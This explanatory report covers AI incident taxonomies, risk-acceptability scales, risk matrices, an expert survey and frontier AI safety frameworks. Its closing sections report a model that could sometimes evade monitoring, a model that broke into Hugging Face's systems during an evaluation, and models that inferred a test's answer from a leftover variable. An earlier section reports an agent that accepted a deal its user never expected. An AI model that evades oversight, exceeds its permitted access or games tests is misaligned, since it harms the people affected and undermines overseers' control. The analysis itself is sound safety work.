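"Overburdening ecosystems" is the one harm that Li and colleagues didn't find in earlier taxonomies. It refers to AI-generated material filling up places meant for human work, such as a magazine's submissions page. Several magazines closed their online submissions because their editors couldn't keep up.

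The 14 failure modes belong to four stages. An incident can involve more than one stage, so the shares exceed 100%.

| Stage | Incidents | Share of 499 | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | 60% | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23), contested use (7) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | 24% | Hallucination (56), failure to comply with contextual norms (36), weakness against adversarial prompts (19), failed safety guardrails (13), failure of common sense (2) |
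| Design | 112 | 22% | Problematic data collection and use (86), poor training data (25), resource demands (3) |
| Release | 9 | 2% | Unanticipated use (6), unclear capabilities or limitations (3) |

Malicious use was the most common failure mode, at 40% of incidents. It ranked first for every type of output except text, where hallucination (a model stating falsehoods as fact) was prevalent. Text systems accounted for 219 incidents.

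Li and colleagues divide the affected parties into those who interact with a system directly and intentionally and those who don't. The first group consists of individual users, organisations that use the system, and its developers or deployers. The second consists of other individuals, other organisations, communities such as visual artists, and society as a whole. Most incidents harmed someone in the second group. Other individuals appear to have been harmed most often, followed by society and then individual users, but the paper shows the figures for each party only as unlabelled bars.

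The counts in the text give a rough minimum for how many incidents harmed some of the parties. Almost all the autonomy harms affected individuals or organisations other than the user, and impersonation alone accounts for 108 of these, about a fifth of the incidents. Almost all the political and economic harms affected society, and political manipulation accounts for 95, also about a fifth. Reputational harm was the only category that tended to affect the people interacting with the system.

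Li and colleagues argue from this that generative AI weakens an ordinary form of accountability, in which whoever benefits from a technology also bears its risks. A user who makes a fake video risks little, while the person in it gets no benefit and may have to sue for any redress. Developers therefore have little commercial reason to protect third parties, and Li and colleagues conclude that outside bodies must require them to do so or give them an incentive to.

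The argument is persuasive for deepfakes, but the contrast may be weaker than it looks in the data. Li and colleagues define malicious use as using generative AI to help harm others, so those 198 incidents have victims other than the user by definition. The coders also emphasised the problem closest to the harm, usually somebody's use of the system. In the California voice-cloning fraud, the caller's malice is closer to the loss than the toolmaker's failure to verify consent. A coder could add a failure of safety guardrails, but has little basis for doing so when a news report doesn't name the tool.

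In their May 2025 preprint, Li and colleagues wrote that use-related issues "caused" most incidents. In the version published in October, they wrote more cautiously that the incidents were "associated with" use-related failures, and added that incident reports usually can't establish causation.

### Why two earlier studies disagree

As Li and colleagues describe it, *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (Velázquez and colleagues, 2024) found nearly the opposite about victims, with the great majority of incidents harming the person interacting with the system. The study used large language models to classify 639 incidents by the type of harm, its origin and who suffered it. Most of the incidents involved no malice. Both studies found that harms to autonomy were the most common.

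*Not my voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) studied 35 incidents involving speech generators and found that most of the harm fell on people who hadn't used the generators.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the technology. Velázquez and colleagues included all kinds of AI, and many older systems cause harm where they are used, as when a driver-assistance system crashes the driver's own car. Generative systems produce content that can reach other people, such as the cloned voice that harmed both mother and daughter in the California fraud.

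This is probably part of the answer, but the studies also classified incidents in different ways. One used language models, and the other two used people. The results further depend on what counts as "interacting". Li and colleagues require direct and intentional interaction, which would exclude a job applicant whose CV an employer ran through screening software. A looser definition could include the applicant and move many incidents from one group to the other.

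Hutiri and colleagues' results are weaker evidence for Li and colleagues' explanation than they seem. Speech generators are well suited to impersonation, so one would expect the victims to be people other than the user. Some of the 35 incidents also came from the two databases that Li and colleagues used, so some may be in both studies. A better test would have the same coders apply one set of definitions to generative and non-generative incidents from the same years.

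All three studies rely on public reports, which cover some harms more than others. Li and Bickersteth expect these reports to over-represent sensational events and harm to celebrities, and to under-represent privacy issues and how companies build their systems. People also hide unauthorised use of AI at work or in their studies.

Suppose, for example, that malicious deepfakes harm 1,000 people and chatbot errors harm 4,000. If reporters covered 20% of the deepfake cases and 3% of the chatbot cases, a database would contain 200 deepfake cases and 120 chatbot cases. Malicious use would then account for 63% of the records but only 20% of the people harmed.

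This kind of bias probably inflates the shares of malicious use and third-party victims in Li and colleagues' data, and the share of impersonation in Hutiri and colleagues' data. Its effect on Velázquez and colleagues' results is harder to guess. A crash that injures a driver makes the news, but a person wrongly refused a benefit may never learn that software was involved, which would make harm to users look more common than it is.

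All three databases omit slow harms because they record single events. Li and colleagues point out that many of these harms, such as addiction, isolation and the loss of critical thinking, may fall mainly on users. If so, better data could narrow the gap between users and third parties. One remedy is confidential reporting, which the research organisation MITRE is developing for AI, but it will help only if people with something to hide are willing to use it.

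### When several parties contribute

The most obvious weakness of sorting harms by actor is that a harm often involves several actors. Li and colleagues criticise the MIT taxonomy for recording only coarse causes, and fake nude images are an example. One organisation releases an image model that anybody can download and modify, another company turns it into a "nudification" tool, and a user uploads a classmate's photograph. Under the MIT taxonomy, the cause is human, intentional and post-deployment, which describes the user well but leaves out both organisations. In every such incident where Li and colleagues could identify the tool, it was built on an open-source model. They argue that the law should do more to limit the making of these images, because rules about removing them put the burden on victims.

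AI agents also make intent difficult to code. When Sebastian Heyneman's agent agreed to a sponsorship in Davos while he slept, the agent presumably meant to accept the offer, but Heyneman didn't expect it. The outcome looks intentional if the coder lists the entity as "AI", but unintentional if the coder lists it as "human" because Heyneman set the goal or the developer omitted a spending limit. The definition of intent doesn't specify whose expectations count, so the coder has to decide.

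"Other" is a poor solution because it groups harms that a person and an AI system jointly caused with harms whose cause is unclear. Someone trying to prevent harm has at least two places to intervene when the cause is joint, but does not know where to start when it is unclear.

Slattery and colleagues accept that the division between humans and AI is a simplification, and that many risks come from interactions between the two. They argue that the taxonomy describes how existing frameworks attribute risks, and that those frameworks rarely explain interactions. A coder who reads only that "the model may leak personal data" would have to invent any division of blame among a data supplier, a developer and a user. Exclusive categories also let users count and compare 1,480 risks, and the database keeps the original descriptions for those who need more detail.

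This is a good defence of the taxonomy as an index to published risks, but it is weaker when somebody applies the labels to an actual event. The facts about each party may then be available, and a single label leaves them out. The choice of label can also affect who gets the blame. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, people held a user less responsible once the story mentioned a careless developer, and a record that allows only one cause can't list both the user and the developer.

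Li and colleagues improve on this by allowing several failure modes per incident. For invented court citations, they recorded both the model's hallucination and the lawyer's failure to check, and judged that the harm needed both, so either a more reliable model or a more careful lawyer would have prevented it. The drawbacks are that the shares no longer add up to 100% and that coders must decide when a contribution is minor enough to leave out.

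Even this scheme doesn't identify every actor. It assigns failures to stages, such as design or use, and one stage may involve several companies. It also groups the makers of a foundation model (a general model that others build on) with the companies that adapt it, though the EU AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. An investigator would need a separate entry for each party, covering what that party did, could have foreseen and could have changed. Public reports seldom include that much detail, so the investigator would need access to the companies' own logs and test results.

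## Grading by likelihood and severity

Regulators need to know more than who caused a harm to decide how much effort to put into preventing the next one. A chatbot that gives out wrong opening hours and one that gives out wrong doses of medicine fit the same causal category (AI, unintentional, post-deployment), but the wrong doses are more important to fix. An acceptability scale grades risks by how far people should tolerate them. The grades are usually based on expected harm, which is calculated by multiplying the severity of each possible outcome by its likelihood and adding up the results.

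There is a good case for grading harms by both likelihood and severity. A rule based only on severity would forbid mains electricity, which kills people every year, and one based only on likelihood would rank spelling mistakes above poisonings because they are more common. Expected harm can also be used to measure what a safeguard achieves, since halving the chance of a loss reduces expected harm as much as halving its size. And a company that fixes its limits in advance has to decide how much risk is too much before it has a finished product to sell.

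### Three regions of risk

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, uses a well-known scale of this kind. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions:

- Unacceptable risks rule out an activity whatever its benefits, unless someone can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons for keeping the activity.
- Tolerable risks are ones that people accept for the sake of benefits such as jobs or electricity. Those responsible must assess them properly, review them and keep them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).
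- Broadly acceptable risks are insignificant or already well controlled, and HSE wouldn't usually ask for more.

ALARP compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. Regulators can favour safety by excusing an operator from a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to that harm. Under that rule, a factory would have to fit a £1.2 million guard rail that prevented injuries valued at £1 million, but probably not one that cost £50 million. The top region instead rests on the idea that everyone has a right to some minimum of protection, however much others would gain.

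HSE gives numerical boundaries only for risks of death.

| Boundary | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Broadly acceptable to tolerable | 1 in 1,000,000 for any individual |
| Tolerable to unacceptable, workers | 1 in 1,000 for an individual |
| Tolerable to unacceptable, public | 1 in 10,000 for an individual |
| Tolerable to unacceptable, one accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 |

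HSE describes these as guidelines, not rigid benchmarks, and admits that the upper limits rarely determine the outcome. The death rate in British construction in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers. Public concern often matters more than the limits. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure activities, even though the historical risk of death was low. In June 2025 HSE was turning the framework into web pages and had no intention of changing its principles.

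A scale for widely used AI would need a limit on total harm in addition to these limits. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and its advice gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a given year. Each user's risk is at the edge of "broadly acceptable", yet about 1,000 people would die each year. The limit on accidents that kill 50 people wouldn't apply, because the deaths would occur separately. HSE recognises that a low average risk can be unacceptable in total, but it sets no numerical limit for this case.

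### Tiers for advanced AI

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss how such a scale might work for the most capable AI systems. The resulting memo, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), suggests four illustrative tiers: "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". A company would decide in advance how to respond to each tier, with measures ranging from filtering a model's output to halting development. It would assign a tier before training, based on a forecast of the model's abilities, and reassess the model during training, before release and whenever circumstances changed. For instance, a model could move to a higher tier if someone discovered a new way round its safeguards, even though the model itself had not changed.

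Caputo and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a system might be acceptable if it had an 85% chance of causing a relatively insignificant harm, or a 1% chance of causing a serious one, but unacceptable if those chances rose to 95% and 5%.

If a single limit on expected harm separates the acceptable cases from the unacceptable ones, and the insignificant harm counts as one unit, the limit must lie between 0.85 and 0.95 units. The serious harm must then be between about 17 and 95 times as bad as the insignificant one, so that a 1% chance of it falls within the limit and a 5% chance exceeds it. The example is therefore consistent with a limit on expected harm only for someone who accepts roughly that ratio. Someone who thinks a serious harm is 1,000 times as bad should reject even the 1% chance.

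The example also doesn't specify a period or number of uses for its 95% limit. A chatbot with millions of users is almost certain to cause some insignificant harm within a day, so a limit that covered all its users would make every popular chatbot unacceptable, but the same limit for a single conversation would be far too lax.

Caputo and colleagues recommend numerical estimates where possible, as in the nuclear and aviation industries. They think cybersecurity is promising for this because organisations already report attacks, and because AI will probably break into weak systems before strong ones, so small losses should give warning of larger ones. Where numbers would be too uncertain, they would have assessors write representative scenarios. The full scenario would define the top tier, and partial versions the lower ones. For example, if the top tier were a week-long national power cut,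 a few hours' cut in one town might belong two tiers down. Some harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, may never fit a numerical scale.

If even scenarios are impossible, Caputo and colleagues would grade a model by its capabilities, roughly as most leading AI companies already do. This is their last resort because capability tests don't measure how many people would misuse the model, how skilled those people are or whether they could get past its safeguards. Governments often know more about such people than AI companies do.

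A common scale would also help with risks that no single company controls. If ten companies each released a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, each model might pass its own company's test, but the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10%.

The biggest difference from HSE's approach concerns benefits. HSE's middle region exists because people get something in return for the risk. Caputo and colleagues agree that benefits should count, but they think nobody can yet measure them well enough, so for now they would base tiers on harm alone. That is reasonable because it is hard to predict whether a particular model will help to cure a disease. But such tiers can only show how large a risk is, and people would still have to decide whether it was worth taking.

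### A small risk matrix

Many organisations don't calculate expected harm for each risk. They use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other, in which each cell has a grade. Suppose a company uses this one for the risks of a customer-service chatbot over a year:

| Chance in a year | Loss under $1 million | Loss of $1 million to $2 million | Loss of $2 million to $3 million |
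|---|---|---|---|
| Over 67% | Acceptable | Tolerable | Unacceptable |
| 33% to 67% | Acceptable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| Under 33% | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The company has four risks to grade:

| Risk | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken refunds | 90% | $900,000 | $810,000 | Acceptable |
| Leak of customer data | 45% | $1.8 million | $810,000 | Tolerable |
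| Offensive replies | 40% | $1.2 million | $480,000 | Tolerable |
| Lawsuit over bad advice | 30% | $2.9 million | $870,000 | Acceptable |

The refunds and the leak have the same expected loss but different grades. The company could defend this by saying that it minds one large loss more than several small ones. But that can't justify grading the lawsuit more leniently than the offensive replies, because the lawsuit would cost more if it happened and has a higher expected loss.

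Moving the boundaries wouldn't solve the problem. On a graph of likelihood against severity, points with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a larger loss must be less likely to give the same product. The edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so the curve cuts through the cells. Smaller cells make the errors smaller but don't remove them.

### Cox's criticism and the replies

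The best-known critic of risk matrices is the risk analyst Tony Cox. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, makes four complaints:

- A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps under 10%, because very different risks land in the same grade.
- It can give the smaller of two risks the higher grade.
- Its grades are a poor guide to spending, because they don't show how much a given sum would reduce each risk.
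- Its inputs need subjective judgement, so two people may give the same risk opposite grades.

Cox also set out three conditions for making a matrix as consistent as possible, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. Every risk in the top grade must be larger than every risk in the bottom grade. A small increase in likelihood and severity must not move a risk straight from the bottom grade to the top. Risks of equal size should get equal grades, at least at the two extremes. For a three-by-three grid with three grades, only the arrangement in the chatbot example meets all three conditions.

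The example is therefore a best case for a matrix. It separates the extremes, since no "acceptable" risk has an expected loss above $1 million and no "unacceptable" one has an expected loss below about $1.3 million. It does worse in the middle, where a "tolerable" risk could have an expected loss anywhere from about $330,000 to $2 million.

Risk matrices in actual use can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox about two fuel leaks rated under a US military standard. The first leak loses an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the second loses ten pounds once a week. The standard would arguably rate the first "medium" and the second "high", but the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much. An article from the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) reports that most of the papers it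 covers have inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

Cox's most serious finding is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when the more likely risks tend to be less severe. Suppose all of a company's risks resembled either the mistaken refunds or the offensive replies. The refunds are more likely, cause a smaller loss each time and have the higher expected loss, but the matrix ranks the offensive replies higher. It would rank every such pair wrongly, while a coin toss would rank half of them correctly. AI risks often follow this pattern, since factual errors are common and usually slight, and disasters are rare.

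Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner who defends matrices, concedes that they can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but objects that Cox judged them by poor examples. Cox's paper has only one table defining levels of consequence, which Talbot considers inferior, and no proper descriptions of likelihood. This is a fair reply to the complaint about subjective inputs, because better definitions would make two assessors more likely to agree. But it doesn't answer the complaint about ranking, since the chatbot matrix misranks the lawsuit even though its boundaries are exact.

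Taggart and Wilke (2025) give a more constructive reply from weather forecasting in *Warnings based on risk matrices*. They describe a matrix for heavy rain in Sydney with numerical limits for every band. The severity levels are rainfall over 100, 150 and 200 millimetres in a day, and the probability boundaries are 10%, 40% and 70%. The forecaster marks one cell for each severity level, rather than one for the whole storm, and the highest grade among the marked cells determines the warning.

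The levels are also nested, so "over 100 millimetres" includes the worse outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 9% chance each to moderate, severe and extreme rain. If the levels were separate, each would fall below the 10% boundary and there would be no warning, even though an 11% chance of moderate rain with no chance of anything worse would trigger one. With nested levels, the first forecast also triggers a warning, because it gives a 27% chance of at least moderate rain.

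Taggart and Wilke also provide a way to score forecasts after the outcome is known, in which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. AI companies could use this method for frequent harms, such as successful scams or leaks of personal data. It would help little with catastrophes, because nobody can check a forecaster's record on events that have hardly ever happened.

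People also defend matrices as a way to explain risks to others. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments on this with 2,699 participants, using made-up flood risks and the probability bands of the UK's National Risk Register. Each band covers likelihoods five times as high as the band below (0.2% to 1%, then 1% to 5%, and so on), but official matrices have often numbered such bands 1 to 5, as if the steps were equal. Participants compared risks better when the labels were 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Matrices didn't always work better than a short paragraph of text.

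Krisper would give up matrices altogether. An assessor would instead estimate a range for each input, have a computer draw thousands of random values from those ranges, and plot how likely the total loss is to exceed any given amount. For new kinds of harm, the ranges would be guesswork. Choosing a cell in a matrix also involves guessing, and unlike a range, the cell doesn't show how uncertain the assessor was.

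Assessors with usable numbers should therefore calculate the expected harm and grade risks by it, adding a limit on very large losses if those matter disproportionately. Without such numbers, a matrix is an acceptable way to record a rough judgement and can separate the highest risks from the lowest, but assessors shouldn't use it to decide which of two middling risks gets funding.

### Asking experts for the numbers

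For many AI risks, the only available numbers come from expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how the group responded. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks over three rounds. According to MIT Sloan, they answered anonymously, and the researchers chose a five-year horizon because it was short enough for grounded judgements but long enough to include emerging risks.

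The experts used five levels of severity, which Thompson sets out in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*. The scale is partly based on one for rating AI incidents.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Intangible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minimal |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Limited or reversible |
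| Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread or lasting |
| Severe | Large-scale loss of life, under 1 million deaths | $100 million to $100 billion | Systemic or irreversible |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Over $100 billion | Civilisational |

Likelihood had no levels of its own. Instead, experts divided 100 points among the five severity levels for each risk, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the data. They assumed that companies and governments would carry on as they were. This method is better than choosing one cell in a matrix, because an expert can show that a risk will probably do modest damage but has a small chance of doing enormous damage.

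The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, and all 24 more than a 5% chance. In Thompson's summary of the early results, the three most severe risks were the use of AI for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; AI systems with dangerous capabilities; and competition that leads companies to cut corners on safety. Thompson adds that every risk stayed above 5% even when the experts assumed that companies and governments took pragmatic measures against it.

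Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 20% chance of AI acquiring dangerous weapons abilities or doing mass harm "that could kill millions". But "catastrophic" also covers a loss of over $100 billion with no deaths, and the question didn't require the harm to come from a single disaster. If Americans' scam losses stayed at Gallup's estimate of $68 billion a year for five years and AI played a part in 30% of them, AI-assisted fraud in the US alone would count as catastrophic. The thresholds also imply an oddly low value for a life. If a million deaths are as bad as a $100 billion loss, each life is worth $100,000, far less than safety regulators usually assume.

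The percentages shouldn't be added up either, because the risks aren't independent. Competition between companies could produce the dangerous capabilities that someone then uses in a cyberattack, and the same catastrophe would count under all three headings. If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 89%, even with 18 at exactly 10% and six at 5%. The published figures are also averages, which a minority of experts can pull up. If eight experts out of ten said 2% and the other two said 45%, the average would be above 10%.

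Even so, the estimates are very high by the standards of industrial safety. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, or 1 in 48. HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people is 1 in 5,000 a year, and such an accident would rate only "substantial" on the survey's scale. The comparison is rough, because HSE's limit applies to one industrial site and the survey covers AI worldwide. But if the experts are even roughly right about deaths, several of these risks are far inside HSE's unacceptable region.

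The estimates for the top severity level also matter more than all the others. A 10% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $10 billion, while a 50% chance of a "substantial" loss adds at most $50 million. A ranking by expected harm therefore depends mainly on the top-level probabilities, for which the experts have the least evidence.

The survey also asked who was most responsible for addressing each risk. Thompson's presentation divides responsibility into obligation (whether an actor should address the risk), capability (whether it can) and causal influence (whether its choices can cause or reduce the harm). The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors, such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*,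 a summary on the forum LessWrong, concludes that this mismatch gives the responsible parties the wrong incentives. This agrees with what Li and colleagues inferred from reported incidents, although the experts judged who should act rather than who caused past harm.

### Leaving a margin

Because these estimates are so uncertain, a developer that sets a limit on risk also has to decide how close a model may come to it. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) advise on this in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. Their profile, from the University of California, Berkeley, adapts NIST's general framework for companies that build large general-purpose models and includes setting "unacceptable-risk thresholds" among its minimum expectations.

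The thresholds can be numerical, descriptive or both. Barrett and colleagues say that a company should base them not only on its own appetite for risk but also on what users, affected communities and society widely regard as unacceptable. As a starting point, they quote NIST's rule that if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or there are catastrophic risks, development and deployment should stop safely until the developer can manage the risks. One of their own examples is an AI agent that can cause physical or psychological harm, for instance through advanced manipulation, and has a substantial chance of not following human intentions. If the developer can't adequately prevent or detect this, it shouldn't build or release the agent. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the Berkeley centre added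 a separate profile for agents in February 2026.

For models that might have unknown abilities, Barrett and colleagues suggest leaving a "margin of safety" between the worst plausible failures and the threshold, as engineers do in other fields. Suppose a company's limit is a 1% chance of serious harm in a year. Its best estimate for a new model is 0.4%, but the true figure could plausibly be three times as high, or 1.2%. Although the best estimate is within the limit, the company would have to add safeguards or improve its measurements until the highest plausible figure was also below 1%.

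Caputo and colleagues similarly propose buffers that would grow with the measurement error and the severity of the tier. A company would need stronger evidence to shrink them in the higher tiers. Buffers also make it harder to profit from a borderline score. In Krisper's example from car safety, changing one uncertain input can move a part from the strictest class to the next one down and halve the work of developing it.

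A margin works well when the uncertainty is a factor of three. If experts' estimates of a catastrophe range from 0.1% to 20%, a margin wide enough to cover the whole range would rule out nearly every advanced model, and a narrower one would leave out some experts' estimates. The developer then can't calculate the answer and has to decide whose estimates to trust.

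## How AI companies grade models and uses

Leading AI companies mostly avoid that choice by grading a model's abilities. Nobody knows before release how many people will try to misuse a model or how skilled they will be, but a company can give the model a difficult task and see whether it succeeds. Past incidents are little help because the worst dangers have never caused measurable harm, so OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows for strong safeguards against harms that have never happened.

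The expected extra harm from misuse in a year is roughly N × u × D, where N is the number of attempted attacks, u is how much the model raises each attempt's chance of success, and D is the damage from a successful attack. If u is zero, the extra harm is also zero, so the company doesn't need to know N.

If the model does help, the expected harm depends on N, the number of attempts. Suppose the model raises the chance of success by one percentage point and each success causes $1 million of harm. Ten attempts a year would then add $100,000 of expected harm, and 1,000 attempts would add $10 million. A test can therefore provide stronger evidence that a weak model adds little risk than it can about how dangerous a strong model is. This is partly why Caputo and colleagues would grade by capability only as a last resort.

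### From a named danger to a decision

The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, follows the usual sequence and starts with how a model could lead to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses that run to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable and severe, was not possible with the tools of 2021, and is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement met these conditions. A single cloned-voice scam is far too small to count as severe, and many harms that build up slowly would fail the last condition.

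OpenAI then sets two capability thresholds in each area. A model at "High" significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while a model at "Critical" could open a new route with no ready precedent. The original version also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI removed because they did not affect its decisions.

OpenAI then runs automated tests before every release that the framework covers. A score above a preset mark suggests that the model may have crossed a threshold, and experts can follow up with slower studies, such as laboratory trials. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since someone may later find a better way to draw them out.

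The preset marks involve considerable judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new tests for the Critical level in biology. OpenAI based the marks on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that setting them was difficult. It also retired an older test in which the model had to pick out working proteins without knowing how many there were. Some versions of the model had inferred from the name of a variable left in the test environment that there was only one.

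If a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI plans safeguards against malicious users and against a misaligned model that causes harm without anyone asking it to. Refusals, monitoring and identity checks address malicious users. Human oversight and restricted permissions help contain a misaligned model. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide and are overseen by a board committee.

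OpenAI must not release a model rated High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical also needs sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The weak point in both rules is what counts as sufficient. A review on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the clearer structure but objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

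### Four frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* originally worked in a similar way, with "AI Safety Levels" that required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. Version 3, from February 2026, describes several dangerous abilities and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess its models together with their safeguards.

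The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) defines "Critical Capability Levels" as those at which a model could pose a severe risk without added safeguards. Extra precautions begin at these levels, so they are closer to OpenAI's "High" level than to its "Critical" level.

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sorts models into three zones using yellow lines, which serve as early warnings, and red lines, which mark intolerable risk. Models in the green zone are fit for routine use, those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled release, and those in the red zone call for a halt.

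| Framework | Grades | What triggers the top grade | Response | Attacker's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High and Critical in each area | A new route to severe harm | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | In biology, novices at High and experts at Critical |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Separate capability thresholds, with no overall top grade | For weapons, helping to make new biological or chemical ones | Company plans, risk reports and recommendations to the industry | Basic technical training for known weapons, skilled teams for new ones |
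| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical Capability Levels, with earlier alerts | Reaching the level defined for an area | A reviewed argument that the safeguards suffice, before release | Attackers with low to medium resources, for weapons of mass destruction |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 | Green, yellow and red zones | Crossing a red line | Suspend development, release or both | Assessed as part of the "threat source", alongside the model's ability and its setting |

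Capability grades seem to leave out likelihood and severity, but they partly account for both when they specify the attacker's skill. Many more people have basic scientific training than can design a pathogen, so a model that helps novices mainly increases the number of possible attacks. A model that helps experts adds fewer attackers but could make a much worse attack possible. OpenAI's biological thresholds reflect this difference. High covers helping a novice make a known threat, and Critical covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. A model also reaches Critical if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat by itself, using laboratory equipment.

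States don't fit neatly into this order because they already have experts. Anthropic's May 2025 policy included a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. For Astra, OpenAI also considered state programmes, along with lone attackers, other groups, insiders and autonomous agents.

OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds don't mention the attacker's skill, which matters less when a model needs less guidance.

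### What "Critical" meant for Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a forthcoming model called Astra. It confirmed the grade on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. Tests had shown that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software by itself, and could sometimes evade monitoring when told to try.

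The table compares the framework's existing provisions for this point with OpenAI's own accounts of what it did.

| Provision in the April 2025 framework | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, then graded Astra using the 2025 thresholds |
| Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused Astra work that didn't meet new security rules, and continued work that did |
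| Sufficient safeguards during development | Isolated test environments, encrypted copies of the model, and monitoring whenever Astra used tools |
| Sufficient safeguards before release | Strengthened refusals and monitoring, and at first limited advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covered. When the monitoring system raised its highest alert, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity.

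It is hard to tell how much of this followed from the grade, because another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links a two-week pause in some training, including some of Astra's, to that incident. OpenAI held back a larger training run until 28 August, when it had met new safety and security requirements. The framework might have led OpenAI to slow down even without the break-in.

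Whether OpenAI kept to the halt provision depends on how one reads it. On a strict reading, all development should have stopped once a model reached Critical, until the company had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical grade, and that it had strong safeguards in place by the time it confirmed the grade. On 1 September it also said that the safeguards must prevent malicious users from carrying out such attacks, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model. But these are aims, and an outsider would need to know how reliably the safeguards must achieve them.

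The provision about updating the framework is clearer. OpenAI seems to have reached Critical before it updated the framework, though it had expected to update it first. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress, and OpenAI's September assessment used the old thresholds.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that both new models met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released that reached High for self-improvement. The framework compares this ability to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It requires only tighter security at that level, but OpenAI also added monitoring and alignment checks. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI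 for admitting the grade, but doubts that the measures would be enough when they mattered most.

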